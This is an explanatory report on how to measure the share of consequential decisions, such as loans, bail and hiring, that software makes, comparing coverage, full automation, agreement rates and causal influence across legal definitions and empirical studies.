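# Measuring how much consequential decision making software already performs

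## What is being asked, and why no single figure exists

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make, or help make, decisions that people in an organisation would otherwise make on their own. Banks use it to approve loans, investment firms to place trades, shops to reorder stock, and employers to screen job applicants and assign shifts. The software may be a fixed rule (decline any applicant under 18), a statistical score or a current AI system. Many of these decisions hardly matter to anyone. A *consequential decision* is one that materially changes someone's access to money, work, housing, care, liberty or a public service, or that commits substantial resources.

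No accepted figure exists for the share of consequential decisions that software makes, partly because data are missing and partly because "make" can mean at least three things here. Even a bank with perfect records would get a different percentage for its own lending under each meaning.

### One loan application

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan. The bank's software reads her credit record and calculates a score for the risk that she will not repay. A second program checks the score, her income and her debts against the bank's lending rules and recommends approval. An underwriter, the employee who judges applications, opens the file, sees the recommendation, reads for four minutes and approves the loan. Did software make this decision?

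The underwriter's decision counts as made by software if the question is about *coverage*, the share of decisions in which software produces a score, ranking or recommendation, whether or not anyone follows it. *Full automation* is the share of decisions in which no person acts between the software's output and the outcome. Her decision falls outside that share because she acted, and clicking "approve" after two seconds would also have counted as acting.

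Most people who ask the question probably have something else in mind, namely whether the software made a difference. *Influence* is how much the chance of an outcome would change if the software's output were different and the case were the same. For a loan, it is

P(approval | software recommends approval) − P(approval | software recommends refusal),

with both probabilities taken for one and the same file. The trouble is that only one of the two recommendations ever appeared on the underwriter's screen.

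Banks can, however, look up the *agreement rate*, which is the share of cases in which the final outcome matches the software's recommendation. An *override* is a final decision by a person that departs from that recommendation. Agreement and override rates can be poor measures of the software's influence, as a made-up example shows.

Two banks could each receive 1,000 applications and look identical on coverage, full automation and agreement. At each bank, software issues a recommendation on all 1,000, so coverage is 100%. The software decides 400 clear-cut applications with no person involved, so full automation is 40%. Underwriters decide the other 600, matching the recommendation in 570 and overriding it in 30, so the agreement rate over all 1,000 is 97%.

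At Bank A, though, the underwriters never look at the recommendation. They match it so often because they use the same income and debt figures as the software. Its influence in those 600 cases is zero, so the average over all 1,000 is 0.40. At Bank B, the underwriters follow the recommendation 95% of the time, whether or not it is sound. Switching it from "approve" to "decline" would cut the chance of approval from 95% to 5%, so its influence in those cases is 0.90 and the average over all 1,000 is 0.94. The software therefore decides two-fifths of the lending at Bank A and nearly all of it at Bank B, but the agreement rate does not show this difference.

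The trend in overrides still has some value. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the nonprofit institute, includes overrides among the warning signs he would watch, along with how much time people have to decide and how wide the AI's authority is. A falling override rate on its own could mean either that the staff have stopped thinking or that the software has improved. Looking at decision time as well can help distinguish the two. If underwriters at a bank spend ten seconds on each file, it is hard to believe that they are working like the ones at Bank A.

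### The baseline is not zero

Consumer lending began to shift from human judgment to statistical scoring decades before the recent growth of AI. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) defines credit scoring as a statistical technology for quantifying a borrower's credit risk. Marketplace's *The history of credit score algorithms* dates the first scoring algorithms to the 1950s, and FICO, the company behind the best-known American score, was founded in 1956. Sally Taylor, a FICO vice president, told Marketplace that scoring "replaced a lot of the human underwriting". Her company sells scores, but official accounts support her. The Federal Reserve describes dramatic changes in the last third of the twentieth century at every stage of consumer lending, from finding customers to managing their accounts. Mortgage lenders began using scores widely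 later, during the 1990s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Scores*.

Nobody seems to have a good measurement of how decisions were made before software began making them. When the Federal Reserve tried to work out how credit scoring had affected the availability of credit, it asked for public comment and held meetings with the Federal Trade Commission, but got little specific evidence. *The Effects of Credit Scoring on the Availability and Affordability of Credit* attributes this to creditors having adopted scoring so long ago that the relevant experience might be decades old. Lenders had also often introduced scores and automated underwriting systems together, which makes their effects hard to separate. This was already a problem in 2007, and it is worse now for anyone who wants to know how many loan decisions have passed from people to software.

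Airline booking is another old case. In the early 1980s, many airlines took bookings through a reservation system that American Airlines had created, and the system listed American's flights ahead of its competitors'. The *Automating Society Report 2019* (2019) recounts that when American's president, Robert Crandall, was accused of manipulation at a congressional hearing in 1983, he replied that the preferential display and the market share it brought were the reason for building the system. Congress passed legislation the next year, which the report says is widely regarded as the first legal regulation of automated decision-making. The software only ordered the list, and a person still picked the flight. Full automation was therefore zero, but coverage was total for bookings made through the system, and influence was large enough to move market share.

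A rising figure for AI doesn't necessarily mean that people are making fewer decisions. Suppose a bank replaces a scorecard from the 1990s with a machine-learning model that does the same job. The share of its loans scored by AI jumps from zero to 100%, but its underwriters have as much work as before because the model replaced only older software. The change still matters to anyone worried about how the new model behaves.

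The line between AI and older software is blurry. In 2024, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's two main financial regulators, surveyed firms about AI, and the models firms reported included decision trees and generalised linear models. Generalised linear models include logistic regression, a standard way to build a credit scorecard. A count of "AI" can therefore include a lot of software that people would once have called statistics.

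### Who wants the number

*AI and the Economy* (2026) lists credit allocation, insurance pricing and hiring among the decisions that algorithms now influence, and argues that AI has become part of the machinery of institutions rather than merely a tool they use. If that is right, economists who study automation would want to know how large a part. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) reviews the available statistics, including investment in AI, the share of firms that have adopted it, robot installations, data centres' electricity use and labour-market projections, and concludes that no single indicator is enough. None of these statistics counts decisions. For example, a firm that uses AI only to tidy up its emails counts as an adopter just as much as one that uses it to set every price.

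A more direct approach is to ask firms. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), a scheme for scoring how far companies have got with AI, includes a question on what fraction of recurring decisions are "AI recommended or fully automated". This wording merges coverage with full automation, and the multiple-choice answers add to the confusion. One option is 10–30% of decisions "AI recommended", with human approval required. The next is 30–55% automated with the possibility of human override, and the one after that is more than 55% fully automated. On this scale, people step back from each decision as software touches more of them, so there is no option for a company where software makes a recommendation in every decision and a manager must approve each one, which is a common enough arrangement.

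Regulators have got closer to a usable number than anyone else, at least in finance. The Bank of England told a parliamentary committee, in its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, that it wants to know where adoption stands and where it is heading so that it can manage risks that may emerge. It relies mainly on a survey it runs with the FCA every two years. The Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports the 2024 results, in which 118 firms described their AI *use cases*, each of which is one deployed application of software in an organisation. Of these use cases, 55% involved some automated decision-making, and only 2% made decisions with full autonomy.

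That 2% is a share of use cases, not of decisions, and a single use case may make one decision a year or millions. The median firm in the survey had nine use cases, and the large international banks had a median of 49. Suppose one of those 49 screens every card payment for fraud without human involvement, and the other 48 help staff write reports. The fraud screen is then 2% of the bank's use cases but makes practically all of its automated decisions. The regulators also asked firms to rate how material each use case was, and firms rated 62% low and 16% high. These ratings provide a rough weighting, but they depend on each firm's own judgement, and the suggested criteria include the firm's solvency and financial performance, which may have little to do with how a decision affects the customer.

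The 2026 edition covered AI agents, systems that can carry out actions as well as recommend them. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 105 firms answered the detailed questions. Of those firms, 80% had deployed agents and 2% had deployed agents with broad autonomy. This 2% cannot be compared with the 2% from 2024, and neither is a share of decisions. The 2024 figure is a share of use cases across all kinds of AI, while the 2026 figure is a share of firms and covers only agents.

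The answer may matter most to researchers who fear a slow loss of human influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people tolerably well partly because they cannot run without human labour and judgement. That dependence weakens as AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute, and companies that insist on close human oversight lose ground to companies that don't. People can lose influence this way without any AI system seizing power or even malfunctioning. Because each handover to AI may look sensible on its own, one would need to track how much has been handed over in total.

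For the economy, Kulveit and colleagues therefore suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make, the amount of money that AI spends without supervision, and AI's share of GDP as a category separate from labour and capital. They also ask at what thresholds human influence becomes critically compromised. The proposal for corporate decisions is sensible, but it has the same ambiguity as the loan example. The 600 files that underwriters handle at Bank B count as decisions that software "primarily" makes if the test is influence, but not if it is full automation.

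The paper also claims, without giving a figure, that people have so far delegated only a small amount of decision making to algorithms, in areas such as product recommendation, trading and logistics, and that individual humans still guide most economic activity. This could well be true if choices are weighted by their effect on the economy. It looks doubtful if they are simply counted, because a trading program can send thousands of orders in the time a board takes to discuss one acquisition.

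Little has filled the gap since. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with AI assistants, observed in January 2026 that empirical work on how AI use affects human empowerment had been limited. In April, *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) stated that no widely accepted metrics exist for tracking the erosion of human decision-making, and proposed some based on the mathematics of group decisions. By November the heads of AI companies were arguing in public about whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent systems. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) attributed the view that they should to some staff at the AI company Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported that the company's chief executive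 called it "absurd" to ascribe the strongest form of that view to him.

### What an estimate needs

Anyone who wants a single percentage has to supply a unit of count, a measure of influence and a set of weights.

The *unit of count* is what counts as one decision: an application, an order, a person affected, or a rule. If a bank's managers agree to refuse everyone with a score below 600, and software then turns away 10,000 people, that is one human decision if the unit is the rule, or 10,000 automated decisions if the unit is the person affected. The unit also determines the *denominator*, which is the full set of decisions, automated or not. The measure of influence must be good enough to distinguish Bank A from Bank B. A *weight* is the importance given to one decision when different kinds are added together. Weights are unavoidable because leaving them out treats all decisions as equally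 important.

With n for the number of decisions of each kind, w for the weight of one of them and I for the average influence of software on that kind, the overall share is

Σ(w × n × I) / Σ(w × n).

In another made-up example, a bank handles 1,000,000 card payments and 1,000 mortgage applications in one day. Software passes or blocks every payment with no person involved (I = 1), and has an average influence of 0.4 on the mortgage applications. If every decision has the same weight, the software's share is 99.9%. If decisions are weighted by the money at stake, at £50 per payment and £200,000 per mortgage, the share is 52%. If card payments are too trivial to count as consequential decisions, only the mortgages remain and the share is 40%.

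## What counts as a consequential decision, and what counts as one

Whether a blocked card payment belongs in the count depends on what "consequential" means. Legal definitions are a natural place to start because legislators and judges had to make them precise enough for a court to enforce. But they wrote them to settle when an organisation owes someone a notice, an explanation or an appeal, and a definition that does this well can still be a poor basis for statistics.

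### Article 22 and the credit score

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling, held that the article applies when three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is "based solely on automated processing", and it has legal effects on a person or affects them "similarly significantly". The regulation's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. Article 22 allows such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents, but a count should include these too because they are still automated.

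As worded, Article 22 covers fully automated decisions with large effects, in any sector. A loan seems to fall outside it if an underwriter opens the file and clicks "approve", although the SCHUFA ruling complicated this.

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held and told it to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

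The court disagreed in December 2023. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the judges read the word broadly enough to include calculating a credit score. Software alone does that calculation, which satisfies "solely". The score also has the required effect, because the German court that referred the case had found that a bank almost always refuses the loan when the score is too low. The score is therefore itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

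This moves the decision from the lender to the agency. The involvement of the lender's clerk doesn't prevent the decision from being "solely" automated, because she has no part in calculating the score. Her habit of following the score counts against SCHUFA, since it makes the score's effect significant. The judges worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender had made a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from the agency, which would have made none, or get one from the lender, which generally doesn't know how the agency calculates its scores.

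Mondaq's *With Reference to the Judgment of the Court of Justice* raises as an open question how much influence counts as "strongly", and the ruling gives no percentage. The phrase "almost all cases" describes how often lenders refuse people with low scores, which is an agreement rate for refusals only. Suppose a bank refuses 98% of applicants with a low score and 70% of those with a good one. Even if the score caused the whole difference, its average influence would be only 0.28, because a good score would raise the chance of approval from 2% to 30%. A bank that never looked at the score could also refuse nearly all the low scorers, for the same reason that the underwriters at Bank A agreed with their software.

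The ruling also concerned a score that one company sells to another. A bank that calculates its own scores can explain them itself, so the gap that worried the judges doesn't arise in the same way. Whether an in-house score is also a decision remains unsettled.

### California retreats, Colorado rewrites

California started close to the SCHUFA position and moved away from it. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Draft Text of Regulations* (2024) covered technology that "substantially facilitate[s]" human decisions, giving the example of a score that a human reviewer uses as a primary factor. After public comment, the agency changed "facilitate" to "replace". Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits* quotes the adopted text, under which a business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses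 the software's output "to make a decision without human involvement". Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027, according to the agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

Human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the software's output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains that the agency wanted to focus on riskier uses and make the rules simpler to implement.

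Critics thought the change badly weakened the rules. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B* records their objection that a company could avoid them with a bare minimum of human review, as they said businesses had done under New York City's hiring law. They also cited research showing that people rely too much on automated systems. The agency replied that a reviewer who has to analyse the output must spend the necessary time on it, so a token review would not qualify. It seems right about its own text, but a bank's records may show only that an employee opened a file and clicked a button. A statistician would struggle to tell from that whether the employee had analysed the output or clicked out of habit.

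On 14 May 2026, Colorado's governor signed a replacement for the state's AI Act, which had regulated "high-risk" AI systems. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). The state's attorney general must finish writing the detailed rules by then (Skadden, *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, 2026).

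The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies when software "materially influence[s]" a consequential decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring, ranking or recommending. The law still applies when a human reviews the decision. It lets a person request "meaningful human review" after a bad outcome, to the extent commercially reasonable, and requires that the reviewer "does not default to the system output".

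California and Colorado have different lists of the decisions they cover. California's, as PYMNTS quotes it, includes lending and other financial services, housing, education, employment or independent contracting, and healthcare. Colorado's adds insurance and essential government services, but its employment category covers only jobs that create an employer-employee relationship. California counts allocating work to employees as a significant decision, while Colorado leaves out routine scheduling that doesn't affect pay or access to a job. Neither list includes criminal justice. California's drafts included it, along with insurance and essential goods and services, but the agency removed all three to simplify implementation, so their removal is little evidence of how much they matter.

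Colorado also excludes fraud prevention, so a count based on its law would omit the million card payments in the earlier example. All three laws cover only decisions about individual people. If a company lets software order £10 million of stock, the order is a consequential decision in this report's sense because it commits substantial resources, but none of these laws covers it.

### The clerk who almost always agrees

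Suppose a clerk at a lender sees a software score and a recommendation for each of 1,000 applicants. She has the authority to override the recommendations but follows 970 of them. She might click through each one in a few seconds without opening the applicant's file, or she might study the score and the file together and usually conclude that the recommendation is right.

| Definition | She clicks through | She studies the file |
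|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, wording alone | Arguable, since a person acts | No |
| SCHUFA ruling, score bought from an agency | Yes: the score is the decision | Yes, if the lender draws strongly on the score |
| California, 2024 draft | Yes | Yes, if the score is a primary factor |
| California, final rules | Yes | No |
| Colorado, 2026 law | Yes | Yes, if the score affects the outcome |

The lender could honestly report that software made none of these 1,000 decisions or all of them. Her 970 agreements don't show which column applies, and under the final Californian rules the count depends on what she did before she clicked. Colorado's test is the easiest to meet. It requires some influence, but a score that tipped only a few of the 1,000 cases could count in those cases.

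The form of the software can also matter. Colorado exempts spreadsheets that require human analysis and do not use machine learning. A scorecard from the 1990s might therefore fall outside the law if a clerk reads it in a spreadsheet, but inside it if a lending program runs the same formula. In California, one commenter argued that a decision based solely on a calculator should be exempt. The agency refused because a business could then avoid the rules by letting an exempt tool make the decision.

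### Simon's premises

Herbert Simon's *Administrative Behavior* (1947) treats a decision as a conclusion that someone draws from premises, some about facts and some about goals. In an organisation, other people supply many of those premises, so we can describe the clerk's position without naming one person as the decision-maker. Her file contains an income figure from the applicant and a repayment probability from the software. A manager has set the minimum score, and the board has decided how much the bank is prepared to lose on bad loans. The clerk may have little to add when she signs.

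*From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms* (Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs, 2024) similarly separates the analysts who design an algorithm from the decision-makers who use it. Its running example is a delivery route. Someone who plans a route by hand can't try every possibility, so the plan usually has some slack that the driver can use. Software that minimises distance removes much of that slack, and analysts rarely include where the driver would like to stop for lunch. The client may have asked for such a punishing schedule, or it may be an unintended result of the analyst's choice of which quantity to minimise. In the second case, the most important premise of the route came from someone who may not have realised they were making a choice.

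Statistical models contain choices of the same kind. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (Kirat, Tambou and colleagues, 2022) reproduces an artificial example in which a model that minimises its average error is right for 97% of a majority group and 58% of a minority. A model that instead minimises the error of whichever group fares worst is right for 83% of the majority and 82% of the minority. A developer who chooses between these objectives can change the outcome for many people, but a lender's records would not list that choice as a lending decision.

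Simon's idea also reveals a weakness in the Colorado definition. The law exempts tools that only summarise or organise information for a human reviewer, as long as they don't produce a score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the outcome. A clerk who reads a software-written summary instead of a 60-page file gets nearly all her facts from software. If the summary leaves out a pay rise, she may refuse a loan she would otherwise have approved, even though the software produced no score or recommendation. Coverage, as defined in the first section, doesn't capture this influence either.

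In *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960), Simon also distinguished *programmed* decisions, which are routine enough for an organisation to have worked out a definite procedure, from *non-programmed* ones, which are new or unstructured and need judgement. He saw these as the ends of a continuum. A clerk who refuses everyone under 18 because the manual requires it is making a programmed decision without a computer. When software takes over her job, the count of automated decisions jumps, but very little judgement moves from a person to a machine, because the manual had already removed most of it. Setting the minimum score is closer to the non-programmed end, and a manager usually still does that.

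### One cut-off and a million applicants

Suppose a manager sets the minimum score at 600, and software then applies it to 1,000,000 applicants with no person involved. This is one human decision if we count rules, or a million automated decisions if we count cases. Adding rules and cases together gives an automated share of 1,000,000 out of 1,000,001, or 99.9999%, which is uninformative.

A third possibility is to count only close cases. An applicant with a score of 350 would fail under any sensible cut-off and one with 800 would pass, so neither requires much of a decision. If there are 2,000 applicants at each of the 20 scores near the cut-off, from 590 to 609, then 40,000 people are close cases, or 4% of the total.

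The bank might send these 40,000 to underwriters and let software settle the rest. The share of decisions that are fully automated then depends almost entirely on the unit:

| Unit of count | Number of decisions | Software decides every case | Underwriters decide the close cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule (the cut-off) | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Case | 1,000,000 | 100% | 96% |
| Close case | 40,000 | 100% | 0% |

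The 96% and the 0% in the last column describe the same bank on the same day. A critic of automation would probably cite the 96%, and the bank would probably cite the 0% to a regulator.

The example also shows that the shares of people and software don't have to add up to 100%, so a finding that software has complete influence over a set of loans doesn't mean that people have none. If the manager had chosen 610 as the cut-off, 20,000 successful applicants with scores from 600 to 609 would have failed. They would also have failed if the software had given each of them ten points fewer. The manager and the software each had an influence of 1 on the same 20,000 outcomes, because a change in either would have reversed them.

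Each unit has a weakness. Rules are hard to count because anyone can rewrite one rule as several. "Refuse applicants who are under 18 or score below 600" could be one rule or two, and a decision tree with 200 branches could be one rule or 200. Counting close cases requires the distribution of scores and a choice of how close is close. If a band of five points either side of the cut-off contains 20,000 people, a band of 20 points either side contains 80,000 at the same density. In practice the case is the best default, because organisations already record applications and an application is what the applicant experiences. But a count of cases should come with a note of who set the rule and what happened near the cut-off.

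### Splitting, bundling and cheap decisions

The number of decisions also depends on what counts as one. One large order to buy shares can reach the market as thousands of small ones. A loan application might go through an identity check, a fraud check, a credit score and an interest-rate calculation, all by software, before an underwriter gives the final approval. Software made four of the five decisions, or 80%, if each step counts, but none if the loan counts as one decision made by the underwriter. After the SCHUFA ruling, the agency's score and the lender's refusal could both be decisions in law, so one rejected application may involve two decisions.

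Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, uses "decision" for any output of an algorithm, which splits decisions as finely as possible. That suits a study of discrimination, which can enter at any step. But a count of decisions defined this way would mostly measure how finely programmers had divided their software.

Bundling distorts the figures in the other direction. If a supervisor approves 500 recommendations with one click, the batch's full automation rate is zero, although she may not have read a single file. Under California's final rules, all 500 would count as decisions made without human involvement.

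Some decisions are made only because software can make them without taking up much staff time. Suppose caseworkers at a benefits office decide 10,000 new applications a year and have no time to recheck the successful claimants. The office then buys software that reviews the eligibility of 10,000 existing claimants once a year. Software now makes half of the office's 20,000 decisions. If the office switches to monthly reviews, software makes 120,000 of 130,000, or 92%. Colorado's law explicitly includes renewals of public benefits, so a count based on its definition would include reviews like these.

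The caseworkers still decide 10,000 applications, and software has taken over none of those decisions. The 92% could therefore badly mislead someone who fears, as Kulveit and colleagues do, that software will displace human judgement. Claimants have a different complaint, because they used to face one decision and now face another every month, any of which might wrongly stop their money. Publishing two figures would help: software's share of the decisions made now, and its share of the decisions that people used to make, which in this office is zero.

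A definition may also exclude too much. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that many small decisions can add up to a large effect, and that software that sets individual prices could leave some groups consistently paying more. Someone who pays £1 extra on each of 400 purchases in a year loses £400, but no single purchase changes her life. Under Colorado's law, a price difference counts only if it is likely to materially limit, delay, deny or otherwise fundamentally alter someone's access to a service. A test applied to one transaction at a time will probably exclude all 400. This report's definition has the same fault unless the year's purchases count as a single decision.

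### Decisions that nobody records

A rejected loan application leaves a record, but there is usually no record of a person who never sees the offer. Colorado excludes advertising, marketing, product recommendations and search from its definition of consequential decisions. California also excludes advertising, and it removed the words "access to" from its definition, leaving the provision or denial of a service.

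Recruitment software can also exclude candidates before a recruiter sees them. One commenter asked the California Privacy Protection Agency to exempt "search term software", which recruiters use to narrow a pool of candidates by keyword. The agency declined, partly because it was unclear what the term would include, and said that its rules would apply if a business used such software to make a significant decision without human involvement. But suppose a recruiter searches for "software engineer" and the system hides a good candidate whose CV says "software developer". The recruiter chooses from the names on the screen and would truthfully say that a person made the shortlist. The hidden candidate gets no rejection letter, and the employer may have no record that anyone rejected her.

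Route planning and credit offers work in much the same way. Bellenguez and colleagues describe the parts of a decision system, which include a generator that builds the possible solutions and a decider that picks one. When software generates the options and a person decides, the records show a human choice but seldom show the options the software didn't build, which may include the one the person would have preferred.

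Unrecorded decisions can easily outnumber recorded ones. Suppose ten million adults would qualify for a credit card, and advertising software shows the offer to two million of them. Of these, 100,000 apply, and underwriters decide every application without software. The bank's records contain 100,000 decisions, none of them automated. If the choice to show or withhold the offer also counts as a decision about each adult, software made another ten million decisions, and its share rises from 0% to 99%.

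That 99% is too crude, because most people who don't see an advert lose nothing. A better measure would count only those who would have applied. One in 20 of the people who saw the offer applied. If the other eight million had applied at the same rate, the bank would have received 400,000 more applications, four times as many as it got. The true number is probably lower, since advertisers aim at people who are likely to respond and some people who weren't shown the offer would have found the card anyway. But even at one in 100, the software would have kept away 80,000 applicants, nearly as many as the underwriters saw.

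## Measuring how much of a decision the software made

A lender's records usually contain the software's recommendation and the outcome of each decision. The lender can calculate several statistics from these, but none measures how much the software influenced the decision.

### Five measures of one clerk

At a hypothetical lender, software recommends approving or refusing each of 1,000 applications, and a clerk makes every final decision. The first three rows of the table sort the applications by how the clerk would react to the software. No lender can observe this, but its records do contain the figures in the approved and refused rows.

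| | Software recommends approval | Software recommends refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk would approve either way | 850 | 30 | 880 |
| Clerk would refuse either way | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Clerk follows the software | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| **Approved** | 880 | 30 | 910 |
| **Refused** | 20 | 70 | 90 |
| **Total** | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Coverage is the weakest measure. Here it is 1,000 / 1,000 = 100%, and it would still be 100% if the clerk never looked at that part of her screen.

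The agreement rate is (880 + 70) / 1,000 = 95%, but this is weak evidence that the clerk deferred to the software. She approved 910 applications, so a program that recommended approving every application without reading any would have agreed with her 91% of the time. When nearly every case is an easy approval, almost any two deciders will agree on nearly all of them.

Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for comparing two raters, corrects for this:

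κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the clerk and the software kept their overall approval rates but decided independently. The software recommends approval for 90% and the clerk approves 91%, so p_e = 0.90 × 0.91 + 0.10 × 0.09 = 0.828 and κ = (0.95 − 0.828) / (1 − 0.828) = 0.71. The program that approves everyone has a kappa of zero. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected when both parties approve most applicants, but not for agreement that comes from both reading the same income figure.

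The difference in outcome rates looks more like a measure of cause:

P(approved | software recommended approval) − P(approved | software recommended refusal) = 880/900 − 30/100 = 0.68

This comparison is flawed because it compares different applicants. Those the software recommends refusing tend to have low incomes and heavy debts, and the clerk would have refused half of them whatever the software recommended.

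Influence compares each application with itself:

I = average over all applications of [P(approved | software shows approval) − P(approved | software shows refusal)]

Only the decisions on the 50 applications in the third row would change, so I = 50 / 1,000 = 0.05. The clerk agrees with the software 95% of the time, but the software determines the outcome of one application in twenty.

The records do at least set an upper limit on influence. As long as the clerk never rejects a recommendation just to defy the software, influence can't exceed the agreement rate, because the software didn't determine the outcome in the cases the clerk overrode. From its records alone, this lender could say only that influence is between 0 and 0.95. A lower agreement rate would narrow that range. If the clerk overrode 60% of recommendations, influence could be at most 0.40. Published override rates for mortgages,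 stock orders and Polish job centres are useful mainly as upper limits of this kind.

Asking the clerk to write down her own decision before she sees the recommendation gets closer to measuring the recommendation's effect on her final decision. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, distinguishes the agreement fraction from the *switch fraction*, how often people change their first decision after seeing the advice. Boudreaux told RAND that he similarly sets out his own ideas before asking a model anything, because he tends to accept whatever it gives him. But most workplaces show the recommendation together with the file, so there is no first decision to record.

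The switch fraction can also understate the software's influence. Suppose the clerk, working alone, would have approved all 50 applications in the third row. She switches only on the 20 that the software recommends refusing, so the switch fraction is 2%. But the other 30 also depended on the software, because she would have refused them if it had recommended refusal.

### Either side of a cut-off

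An applicant who scores 599 is almost exactly as risky as one who scores 600. If software recommends refusing the first and approving the second, a jump in approvals between the two scores probably comes from the recommendation.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses a cut-off like this to study about 131,000 bail cases in Kentucky from 2011 to 2013. Court officers scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested from 0 to 24, and could tell a judge by phone whether the risk was low, moderate or high. From June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, meaning a score below 14. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

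Under the new law, defendants just below the line were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get release without money bail than those just above it. Part of that gap arose because judges heard "moderate" rather than "high" for defendants below the line, and because those just above it were more likely to have an earlier felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points, so Albright subtracts the old gap and attributes the remaining 6.2 points to the recommendation. Some judges probably didn't ask for the risk level until the law made it compulsory. Allowing for this, the effect is between 4.6 and 6.2 points, compared with a base rate of 16%.

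This estimate covers marginal cases, which may be quite unlike the rest. At the invented lender, the 50 applications in which the clerk follows the software are probably close calls. If 40 of them are among the 80 applications nearest the cut-off, comparing applications there would give an influence of 0.50, ten times the lender's average.

Albright therefore also compared all the low- and moderate-risk cases with the high-risk ones, before and after the law. Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points from a base of 31%, although some of that increase may have come from judges hearing the risk level for the first time. The recommendation probably changed the outcome for around one defendant in eight, even though judges still demanded money in roughly half the cases where the law recommended against it. Someone who looked only at those overrides might have concluded that judges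 were ignoring the recommendation.

### Scores shown at random

A randomised trial needs no cut-off. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes one that began in Dane County, Wisconsin, in 2017. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, a points formula that uses age and criminal history to predict whether a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A second formula turns the points into a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, a signed promise to return to court.

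Court staff calculated the assessment in every case. If the case number ended in an even digit they gave the judge a printout, and if it was odd they kept it back. A clerk handed out the numbers in sequence, so prosecutors could not steer a case into one group or the other. The published analysis covers 1,891 first hearings, and Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, give the counts for each combination of recommendation and decision. All five measures can be set beside those of the invented lender:

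| Measure | Invented lender | Dane County, score withheld | Dane County, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Agreement rate | 95% | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Difference in outcome rates | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Influence | 0.05 | 0 | about 0.12 |

The middle column matters most because the judge never saw those recommendations. They had no influence, yet the judge matched 70% of them. Signature bonds were also 28 percentage points more common where the formula favoured them, because the judge and the formula were both using the same criminal record. An analyst who had only the last column would have put the software's influence at 0.40, more than three times the correct figure.

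Showing the printout raised agreement by 5.6 points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 10 points. When the formula recommended a signature bond, the printout raised the share of signature bonds from 85.1% to 88.6%. When it recommended cash bail, the printout cut the share of signature bonds from 56.7% to 48.4%. Adding the two changes gives the influence of about 0.12, assuming each recommendation would shift every case by the same amount. This assumption can't be checked from the trial, which compared a recommendation with no recommendation and never swapped one recommendation for the other.

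The totals don't show any of these changes, because those in one direction cancelled out those in the other. The judge granted 705 signature bonds in each group. This helps explain why Imai and colleagues reported little overall impact. Anyone who evaluates software by checking whether the approval rate moved could also miss changes that cancel out.

The result can also be expressed as how often the judge gave way to the recommendation. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) divides the change in decisions by the share of people deciding without advice who disagree with the recommendation. The calculation should be done case by case, but a rough version for Dane County is 5.6 / 30.1, or 19%. By this estimate, the judge switched to the recommendation in about a fifth of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed with it.

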